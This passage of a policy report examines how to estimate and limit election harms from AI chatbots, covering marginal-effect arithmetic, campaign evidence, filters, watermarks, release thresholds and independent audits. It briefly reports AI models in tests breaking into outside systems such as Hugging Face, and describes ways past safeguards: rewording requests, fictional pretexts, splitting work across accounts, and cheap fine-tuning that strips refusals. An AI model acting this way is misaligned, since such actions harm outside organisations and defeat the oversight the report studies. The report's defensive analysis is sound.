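### What would have happened anyway

The last factor in the formula turns the total into a marginal effect, which counts only the harm the model adds. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued for this measure, later applied it to real cases in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

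One of the best-known fakes of 2024 was a January phone call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A voice impersonator could have recorded much the same message, so the marginal effect of the AI was probably close to zero.

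This reasoning works well for a single recording, but less well for large volumes. At $300 each, 5,000 different recordings would cost $1.5 million without AI. The cost difference is even larger for conversations. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents in computing costs per conversation, so generating 500,000 would cost about $25,000. A campaign using canvassers would have to pay them for every hour they spent talking.

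The marginal effect also depends on which tools count as already available. Suppose five developers release equally persuasive chatbots in the same month. Each can argue that its own marginal effect is zero because voters would have heard the same arguments from the other four, yet together the five could change thousands of votes. A developer should therefore publish its estimate both before and after subtracting the effect other tools would have had (5,000 and 2,500 in the example), so that readers can see how much the subtraction lowers it.

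### Why direct measurement fails

Researchers could try to replace these assumptions with a measurement. In the example, the chatbot makes each person it reaches half a percentage point more likely to vote for the candidate than existing tools alone would (3 × ⅓ × ½). To detect that difference, researchers could randomly assign people to the new chatbot or an older tool, then ask how they voted.

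A study needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d² people in each group, where p is the share who would vote for the candidate anyway and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect of this size). If p is 50% and d is 0.5 percentage points, each group needs about 157,000 people. In total, the study would need about four times as many people as the largest persuasion study so far.

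Asking people beforehand how they intend to vote would reduce the number of participants needed. If their answers explained three-quarters of the variation in how they later voted, about 40,000 people in each group would be enough, instead of 160,000. But the ballot is secret, so researchers would have to trust people's own accounts of how they voted. The larger study would also change about 2,400 votes if every conversation favoured the same candidate, doing almost as much harm as it was designed to measure.

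Opinion polls are no substitute because they can't reliably detect an effect as small as the one in the example. The 2,500 votes are 0.025% of the total, and a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is about 120 times as large.

An effect this small can still exceed the winning margin. If 2,500 people switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 5,000 votes. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. If 269 of his voters there had chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have won.

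Most elections aren't that close, and the developer can allow for this by assuming, for example, that any winning margin from 0 to 10 points is equally likely. The margin then has a 0.5% chance of being under 5,000 votes. In half of those cases the chatbot would favour the candidate who would have won anyway, so its chance of changing the winner is about 1 in 400. That chance rises to 1 in 100 if the chatbot reaches 20% of voters, and falls to 1 in 20,000 if it reaches 0.1%.

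In a parliamentary election, it also matters where the changed votes are. If 2,500 were spread evenly over 200 constituencies, each would have only 12 or 13. Ten close seats would have 250 each if the changed votes were concentrated there, enough to reverse any result decided by fewer than 500 votes.

### Evidence from campaign experiments

Political scientists had run many experiments on whether campaigns change votes before chatbots existed. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 existing studies of contact such as post, phone calls and canvassing in US elections with nine new ones of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. From the existing studies, they estimated that contact in the last two months persuades about one voter in 800, and at most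 one in 175.

These figures already describe votes close to polling day, so they can replace both the 3 points and the one third in the example. After halving for changes that would have happened anyway, one person in 800 gives about 310 votes and one in 175 gives about 1,430, compared with the original 2,500.

Kalla and Broockman explain the result by arguing that, by polling day, most voters have already absorbed the information they care about and can follow their party on the rest. Campaigns did persuade people when they contacted them many months before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had faded where researchers checked again. Contact also had clear effects in primaries and ballot measure votes, where voters have no party label to follow. A developer should therefore assume a larger effect for a referendum than for a general election.

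The same review shows that a finding of "no effect" can establish little. Eight earlier studies of personal contact near an election found an average effect of minus 2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of more than 1. The nine new studies were much more precise and also mostly found no effect, so the conclusion rests on better evidence than the earlier studies alone.

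The conclusion still may not hold for AI. The experiments covered human canvassers and ordinary campaign material, and recent chatbots have been more persuasive than professional canvassers in direct comparisons. A zero effect on people's choice of candidate also doesn't rule out an effect on turnout, which campaigns can raise. A false story about stolen postal ballots, for example, would mainly affect whether people vote.

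### Evidence from elections since 2024

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, followed elections around the world in 2024. Its researcher Sam Stockwell told the UK Parliament in January 2025 that the institute had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). There was little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with the message. This prior agreement also affects the formula, because reaching 500,000 committed supporters changes almost no votes.

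By May 2024 the institute had counted AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. Some of the 112 had not yet taken place, so that share understates how common interference was. The researchers also looked for candidates who lost when observers expected them to win. That method would reveal a large upset but not a half-point shift, because forecasts are often wrong by more than that. In the US campaign later that year, the institute found far more viral AI disinformation than elsewhere, though still a moderate amount (Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*).

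The evidence for 2025 is mostly about methods rather than effects on votes. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes attempts to lower turnout, fakes that were harder to debunk, and efforts to plant false material in sources that chatbots use.

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) measured AI content in the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 US candidates from 2023 to 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often didn't disclose that they used it. The researchers had to exclude texts shorter than 70 tokens (roughly 50 words), including many social media posts. Challengers used more AI than incumbents. Because incumbents usually win, simply comparing AI use with election results might wrongly suggest that AI loses votes.

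The same problem affects accounts of the 2026 midterms. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that AI adverts had not swayed voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas, but that doesn't show that the fakes had no effect, because he might have won by more without them. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the AI adverts that Deck describes, and the party suffered heavy losses. Those losses don't show that the adverts backfired either, because voters were also reacting to other things.

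### Sceptics and their critics

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on election results and that traditional sources of influence mattered much more in 2024. Good evidence supports this view. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, cite a count in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or old footage, were seven times as common as AI content.

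Kapoor and Narayanan also offer a reason why better technology may not change this. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and such claims don't need to be well made. More falsehoods would compete for the same small audience of partisans. They caution that this argument may apply best to polarised, close races between parties that are equally able to reach voters.

Critics of the sceptical view first question the data. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics found the existing evidence so thin that they built their own archive of campaigns' AI material with the main association of US political consultants. They describe this work in Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*. They were partly reacting against exaggerated stories about deepfakes, so poor data weakens alarming claims as much as reassuring ones.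 They also wanted to cover local races, which get less attention from news organisations. Stockwell thinks the risk to results is higher in local races because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers cover them.

The age of the evidence is also a problem. The 2024 studies mainly counted public images, recordings and posts, and could not observe what chatbots told people in private. They are therefore weak evidence about political conversation with the more persuasive models people use now. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) argues that AI persuasion already affects electoral politics, because campaigns can produce large volumes of authoritative-sounding information. This argument is about how much campaigns can produce, but the Meta adverts showed that few people may choose to engage with it.

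The sceptics have the better case that fake images and mass-produced text did little to change votes in national general elections, at least up to 2024. Their case is much less secure for persuasive conversations, false information about how to vote, and local races or referendums, because researchers have either barely studied these areas or found that ordinary campaigning works there. A developer that uses the 2024 findings to justify a low estimate should say which of these risks the findings cover.

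### Harms that votes do not capture

AI can damage an election without changing who wins. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research which found that deepfakes are more likely to reduce trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of any one candidate. Researchers usually measure lost trust by surveying people before and after polling day about whether officials count votes accurately. But the losing side's confidence tends to fall anyway. If trust drops by 5 points after an election with many fakes, the survey can't show how much of the drop is due to AI, to a defeat or to a politician alleging fraud.

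People may also reject genuine evidence. During the 2024 US campaign, a claim that photographs of crowds at a Kamala Harris event were AI fakes went viral, although thousands of people had been there (Atlantic Council, 2024). The "liar's dividend" is the advantage public figures gain when they can dismiss real evidence of wrongdoing as fake. Researchers can measure this doubt by showing people a mixture of genuine and fake recordings and counting how often they reject the genuine ones. But asking people to look for fakes makes them more suspicious than usual, so the result may overstate the problem. Counting politicians' false denials avoids this, but misses people who stop believing genuine recordings without saying so.

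Intimidation can affect who stands for office. Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female politicians in the UK, many of whom said it had distressed them, and warns that it could discourage women from standing. Another candidate received abuse after people wrongly claimed that he was an AI invention. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that election officials also increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it linked to AI. Researchers can count reported threats or track the share of candidates who are women, but many victims never report threats, and people who decide not to stand don't appear in lists of candidates. The share of women also changes for other reasons, such as parties' selection rules.

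Slow changes in what people believe are the hardest to detect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that people are adding generative AI to already complex processes, which makes it hard to trace later changes back to the AI. Researchers could ask the same people factual questions every year and compare heavy users of chatbots with everyone else. But heavy users differ from other people in age, education and interests. People who never use a chatbot also still read articles and posts written with one, so eventually there may be no unaffected group left to compare.

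Each step can also be too small to detect. If a chatbot moved its users' views on some question by a tenth of a point each month, the total after five years would be 6 points. By the same sample-size formula, detecting one month's change would require about 4 million people in each group, twice the number of users the chatbot in the example has.

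## Testing safeguards and deciding on release

If the estimated harm is too high, a developer can add safeguards, repeat the tests and then decide whether to release the model. Most safeguards against election misuse are part of the product built around the model, so they work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers.

### Refusals and links to official information

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as one for a forged memo saying that ballots have gone missing. Testers check this by making hostile requests, then rewording them, translating them, inventing an innocent purpose or spreading them over several messages. Refusals tend to fail when a request looks harmless, as when the five party supporters in the earlier scenario asked for a picture of torn mailbags "for a short film". A model that always refused such requests would also refuse real film-makers.

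A chatbot can also direct voters to the electoral authority by showing a link beside its answer or in place of it. Testers check how often the link appears, whether it leads to the right authority and whether the answer beside it is correct. A link that depends on words such as "vote" or "ballot" won't appear when someone writes, "The card never came, can I still go on Sunday?" People may also read a wrong answer and ignore the link. A developer can measure this by giving volunteers a wrong deadline, with and without the link, and counting how many find the right one.

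### Filters and lawful political activity

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks each request before it reaches the main model or each answer before it reaches the user. An input filter can stop a request that openly states a plan to deceive. An output filter can catch a forged memo even if the user disguised the request. Neither can detect how the user will use the text, so 200 messages written as if by worried residents may pass if the user says they are for a novel.

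Suppose 0.1% of the 100,000 election requests a day in the example are abusive, which is 100 requests, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it blocks 90 abusive requests and 999 legitimate ones, so about 92% of what it blocks is lawful political activity. Over six weeks it would block almost 42,000 legitimate requests.

The filter produces this result because abusive requests are so rare, not because it is a bad filter. To keep legitimate requests to no more than half of those blocked, it could wrongly flag at most 0.09% of legitimate requests. The developer would need to run about 3,300 legitimate test requests without a single wrong flag to show with 95% confidence that the filter met that standard.

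The developer could have staff review the flagged requests. At a minute each, the 1,089 requests would take 18 hours a day, and employees would be reading people's private political conversations. Running the flagged requests through a second filter would cost less. If it also flagged 90% of the abusive requests and 5% of the legitimate ones, and the developer blocked only those, 81 abusive and 50 legitimate requests would be blocked, but 19 abusive requests would get through instead of 10. The real result would probably be worse, because filters trained on similar examples make similar mistakes.

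Over-blocking therefore needs its own test, with legitimate requests that resemble abusive ones. Examples include a leaflet attacking the government's record on rents, a comedy sketch in which the prime minister resigns, and a question about whether someone really burned postal ballots. Journalists and fact-checkers are especially likely to be blocked because they have to quote a false claim to check it. Election officials have the same problem when they draft a warning about a hoax. A large party can hire a copywriter if the chatbot refuses to help, but a local candidate working alone may have no alternative.

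A filter's average rate of wrongful blocks can hide a higher rate for some users. Suppose 10% of legitimate requests are in a minority language, and the filter wrongly blocks 5.5% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is 1%, but speakers of the minority language receive 55% of the wrongful blocks. The developer should report the rate for each language, and test the same request on behalf of each political party to check that the filter doesn't favour one.

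Exempting trusted users from filters could reduce over-blocking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes such exemptions for users whose work would otherwise trigger the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons. For elections, however, the developer would have to decide which newspapers and parties to trust, and new parties would probably find it hardest to qualify.

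### Labels and hidden marks

Article 50 of the AI Act has required suppliers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50.

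Organisations that publish deepfakes must also visibly label them as AI-made. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign can therefore publish AI-written articles without a label if an editor checks them and takes responsibility for them. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no disclosure duty, so a volunteer who posts a forged picture in a neighbourhood group may not have to label it, which would leave only the supplier's hidden mark.

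More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on marking AI content. One of them, OpenAI, uses two methods, which it says now extend to audio. C2PA attaches a signed record of a file's origin, and SynthID hides a pattern in the content. The pattern can survive a screenshot, which removes the attached record, but heavy editing may destroy it. To test the marks, a developer can crop, compress, photograph and re-record 1,000 marked files, then count how many a detector still recognises.

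The developer should also run the detector on genuine files. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million real campaign photographs, it would label 1,000 of them AI-generated, and politicians could use those errors to dismiss real evidence. Even a perfect detector can't establish whether a post is true. The picture of the locked polling station would carry a mark, but the false claim was in the caption.

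### Account monitoring and staged release

Developers monitor accounts to find patterns across requests that seem ordinary one at a time. OpenAI (2025) describes teams that monitor use, act against accounts that break the rules, and pass what they learn to the people who train its models. Anthropic updates its usage rules and filters based on how people use its models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a sensible aim for monitoring, which is to stop malicious users before they reach an unacceptable scale of harm. A test should therefore measure how quickly the company stops them. Testers can open accounts, run a mock influence campaign without publishing anything, and record how much material they obtain before the company bans them. The five supporters in the scenario could collect all their material in an afternoon, so a ban three days later would come too late. Monitoring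 also fails when operators divide the work among many accounts or move to another company's model.

Before a staged release begins, the developer should set the conditions for expanding access beyond the first small group, such as a maximum rate of wrong answers about voting. A small group can reveal common errors but is likely to miss rare misuse. If one user in 10,000 is a propagandist, a trial with 1,000 people has about a one-in-ten chance of including one, while the 2 million expected users would include 200.

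### Safeguards on downloaded models

Most of these protections disappear when people can download the weights.

| Safeguard | What to measure | If people can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Share of hostile requests refused, including reworded ones | Last only until someone retrains the model |
| Links to official information | Share of voting questions that get the right link | Lost, unless the new operator adds them |
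| Filters | Abusive requests caught and legitimate ones blocked | Lost, because the user can leave them out |
| Hidden marks | Share still detectable after editing | Easy to leave out if a separate program adds them, harder if training built them into the model |
| Account monitoring | Material obtained before a ban | Lost |
| Staged release | Problems found at each stage | Possible before publication, but not afterwards |

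Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard. Removing safeguards can be cheap. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues overcame the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it (training it further) on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the problem isn't limited to downloadable models. But a company can screen how such a service is used, or close it.

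A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should itself remove the model's refusals and test the result, because a determined propagandist will use that version. The developer can still offer the model through an API first and delay publishing the weights until after the election.

### Where developers draw the line

An acceptance line is the level of risk above which a developer won't release a model. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers for harmful manipulation, but the leading developers have published little that anyone could measure.

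In December 2023, the first version of OpenAI's framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had said it would not release a model posing more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, which now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI excluded persuasion mainly because it didn't fit the criteria for a tracked risk. Such a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A manipulated election might well be impossible to remedy, but it would rarely cause harm of that kind. The exclusion follows from OpenAI's definition of severity, but OpenAI chose that definition, which leaves out damage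 to democratic institutions. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as standards for showing where content came from.

OpenAI now relies on other measures. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These can reduce harm, but none sets a level of persuasiveness that would stop a release. The *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that the models in use did not yet fully follow it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune that it remained to be seen how the change would work in politics.

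OpenAI returned to harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet EU and Californian law. The company explicitly includes election interference but sets no tiers for it and calls its own approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing models beforehand. That argument is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on accounts and distribution, but weaker for persuasive conversation, which experiments can measure before release. OpenAI's position also fits poorly with the Code's requirement for "clear and measurable thresholds" for each identified risk, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The public document is a summary, so the version for the AI Office may contain more.

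Google does have a written threshold. It added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In the April 2026 version, a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that is reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google gives no number for "substantially" or "severe", and labels this level exploratory too.

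Google DeepMind (2026) presented its experiments as a way to track models' ability to manipulate people, but the framework does not specify what experimental result would reach the critical level. For some other risks, Google has added a lower level that covers significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation, so a model that could swing a close regional election might fall below the critical level, the only one that applies.

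The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for persuasion or manipulation. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage rules and its research on social effects. Anthropic says its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers harmful manipulation and has a system of tiers, but the company's description of that system gives no figure for manipulation.

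The same gap appears in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It suggests a numerical tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it solves half of the challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For harmful manipulation, it has only a placeholder for the developer to replace with a measurable tier.

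The developer in the example could set numerical limits for what it can measure. It might refuse to release the chatbot unless the upper bound on the rate of answers that could make someone lose their vote is below 0.1% in every official language. Showing this would take about 3,000 questions per language without a failure. For persuasion, "more persuasive than a professional canvasser" is clear enough to test, but several models already meet that standard, so it cannot serve as the tier the developer has yet to reach. Any number will be partly arbitrary, but setting it before seeing the results prevents the developer from choosing one that its model happens to meet.

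### Releases that changed

No developer has publicly reported stopping a release because a model exceeded a risk threshold for persuasion or manipulation. The closest case is from February 2025, when OpenAI released its deep research tool in ChatGPT but kept the underlying model out of its API while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion. Withholding the model was a precaution, since OpenAI had rated its persuasion risk "medium", which the company's safety framework allowed. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework two months later and offered deep research models through the API that June.

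Thresholds for hacking ability have had more effect. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level. Within two weeks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it had paused its largest planned run of one kind of training and begun preparing another version of its framework. A separate incident, in which an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during a test, contributed to those decisions. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

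The cyber threshold describes a task that testers can set rather than a simple number. To reach it, a model must find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A manipulation threshold would need a similarly concrete task before it could affect a release.

### Recording the remaining risk

OpenAI's Safeguards Report, which it uses for its tracked risks, is a useful format for recording residual risk. It lists each way harm could happen and the safeguards against it, followed by evidence of how well those safeguards work, the limits of that evidence and the risk that remains.

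Recording only that the filter in the example "catches 90%" would be incomplete. Ten abusive requests a day would get through, or 420 over six weeks. If each produced 200 messages, as in the scenario, the total would be 84,000. If the 90% came from a test in which the filter caught 270 of 300 hostile requests, the 95% interval is about 86% to 93%, so about 300 to 580 requests could get through over that period. The developer should record that range, the 42,000 legitimate requests blocked, and its assumption that 0.1% of requests are abusive.

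Public documents rarely connect safeguards with risks in this way. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 12% acknowledged disinformation and influence campaigns, and 16% acknowledged false information that AI spreads by accident. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimated 3.9% and 8.8%.

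The study measured whether companies acknowledge a risk, so it can't show how many are addressing disinformation. Although 71 of the 100 largest reported some action on AI risks, they seldom gave enough detail for the researchers to match an action to a risk. The low percentages are also unsurprising because most of the companies use AI without developing general-purpose models, and an oil company, for example, has little reason to discuss propaganda. The sample excludes companies that weren't publicly listed at the time, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

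### Who should sign

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories of the Code of Practice must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking each systemic risk. Companies divide the final decision differently. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Google gives the decision to an "appropriate governance function", which its framework does not identify.

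At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The rule covers catastrophic risks, but it would suit election risks well, because a developer can almost always argue that its model's marginal effect is small.

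For the release in the example, two people should sign separate statements. The head of testing should confirm that the record describes the results fairly, including any that point against release. A senior executive should then accept the residual risk in their own name. The head of testing shouldn't report to whoever is responsible for the launch date. If a tester disagrees with the decision, the record should include the objection. A release six weeks before a vote should also require the board's approval, since the company may have a commercial interest in who wins.

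### When to test again

OpenAI requires a new assessment when a change means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant features. Google repeats its full assessment if an updated model is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the original case for release. Both rules suit weapons and hacking risks, which depend mostly on what the model can do, but an election can make a model riskier even if the model hasn't changed.

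| Change | Why the old results may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Search access | The chatbot can repeat false claims from web pages | Accuracy and known falsehoods, in every language |
| New tools, such as email or posting | The model can distribute material as well as write it | Agent tests in a closed environment, and account monitoring |
| Fine-tuning | Further training can weaken refusals, even if nobody intends it | Hostile requests, over-blocking and even-handedness |
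| A newly called election | Dates, candidates and voting rules are new | Voting questions, official links and requests that name candidates |

A snap election leaves little time for testing. President Macron dissolved France's National Assembly on 9 June 2024, and the first round of voting was three weeks later, on 30 June. Testing for 20 business days, the example in the Code of Practice, would have run past that vote. A developer therefore needs to prepare questions, graders and contacts at the electoral authority for each large market before anyone calls an election. It can then add the dates and candidates to the questions within days, and switch off any feature that fails, such as realistic images of candidates, until it passes.

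## Checking a developer's claims

Nearly everything in an election-risk report comes from the developer that wants to release the model. Readers can check the report's arithmetic, but not whether the model really gave the answers listed in the report. An independent evaluator can check the answers only with evidence that the developer holds.

### Five claims to check

An election-risk report depends on five claims. A checker should verify them in order, because if one is false, the later ones matter less. For example, if the tests never took place as described, it hardly matters whether the company released the model it says it tested.

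| Claim | Evidence needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the tests as described | Every question, answer, setting and grade, with dates | Test logs |
| The tests fit the risk | The risk list and scenarios, and a sample of real requests without personal details | The test plan, usage logs and a version without filters |
| The report gives all the results | A plan filed before testing, and a list of every run | Complete test logs |
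| The released model is the one tested | A digital fingerprint of the weights, and a record of instructions, filters and search settings | The weights, or somebody trusted to fingerprint them |
| The safeguards work in the live product | Responses to hostile and legitimate requests, and records of blocks and bans | Public use for the responses, logs for the rest |

A checker can confirm that the tests took place mainly by examining records. If the developer in the example reports 1,000 voting questions, the checker should be able to pick 60 at random and find the saved answer, model version, date and grade for each. If 5% of the records were missing or altered, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Regrading those 60 answers would also show whether the original graders were too lenient.

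It takes more judgement to decide whether the tests fit the risk. A thousand questions about registration deadlines would not show whether the model correctly states the rule that stops postal voters from voting in person. To find out whether the questions resemble what people ask, the checker needs a sample of real requests, which only the developer has. The checker also needs a version of the model without filters or refusals to repeat the tests of what it could do without its safeguards, and developers have good reason to guard that version closely.

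Selective reporting is the hardest problem to detect from outside. A model that gives bad answers 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 questions without one. If the developer runs the test five times with fresh questions, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 22%. The developer could then publish only that run, and every record of it would be genuine. The simplest protection is for the developer to give the checker its test plan before testing starts and then account for every run.

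A checker can confirm that the released model is the one tested by comparing the hashes of the two. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any number in the weights changes. Developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, so they need to test and hash the compressed version. The product's instructions, filters and search settings can also change the answers, and the hash doesn't cover them. Anyone can compute the hash of published weights. If the model runs only on the company's computers, an outsider can instead compare new answers with the reported ones, which would reveal a large change but probably not a small one.

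Anyone with an account can check some of the live safeguards, for instance by asking for the forged postal service memo or looking for the link to the electoral authority. But an outsider can't measure how many legitimate requests the filter blocks across all users or how quickly the company bans propagandists.

### Who checks, and who pays

| Checker | Main strength | Who pays | Conflict of interest |
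|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand evidence and punish false answers | Taxpayers, or levies on companies | Its government may care who wins the election |
| Government testing body | Technical staff, and sometimes access before release | Taxpayers | The same, and it may rely on developers' cooperation |
| Paid auditor | Experience in examining records | The company it audits | Wants the company to hire it again |
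| Non-profit evaluator | Specialist knowledge and a reputation to protect | Donors, and sometimes developers that supply free computing | Needs developers' goodwill to get access |
| Researcher or journalist after release | Chooses the questions and publishes freely | Universities, newsrooms or donors | A dramatic failure attracts more attention than a clean result |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues for reform on the grounds that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors the companies choose. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators so that they depend less on the companies they assess. "Entirely" is too strong for elections, because broadcasters, NewsGuard and non-profits have tested chatbots' answers without being chosen by the developers. The claim is more accurate for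 checks that require logs or an unfiltered version of the model.

Even an evaluator that refuses payment can depend on a developer. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models, running in a test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, the non-profit evaluator, investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI supplied free. METR also relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. OpenAI could have made the work much harder by withholding the credits, though neither the credits nor the use of that model shows that METR's findings were wrong.

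This problem affects election tests less because many of them are cheap. Generating a thousand answers of a few hundred words each would probably cost less than $100 at ordinary API prices. Graders' time costs more, but a university or newsroom could afford both. An evaluator should therefore pay for its own accuracy tests and accept free access only for what it can't buy, such as an unfiltered version.

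California has begun to regulate the people and organisations that check AI developers' claims. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). The state must certify the verification organisations by January 2028. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced companies and whether to define an adequate audit. Without such a definition, two auditors could both sign reports on the same chatbot when one had tested its answers and the other had only confirmed that a policy existed.

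Companies also have internal checkers, whose work the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) calls "risk assurance". They can see more than most outsiders, but they work for the company whose claims they check.

### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any body that checks general-purpose models. These powers come from four articles of the AI Act and took effect on 2 August 2026.

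- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
- Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
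- Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. Suppose the developer in the example ran its test five times, published the clean run, and told the AI Office that there had been only one. The Commission could fine it for that answer without proving that the chatbot had harmed any voters.

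Even with these powers in place, a developer may release a model without waiting for the AI Office to examine it. The powers also leave open whether a wrong polling date counts as a systemic risk. The AI Office might have to argue that it does before ordering a developer to reduce that risk.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026) and covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright (Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first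 requests for information*.

By October the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that had broken into outside organisations. It did so after finding that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

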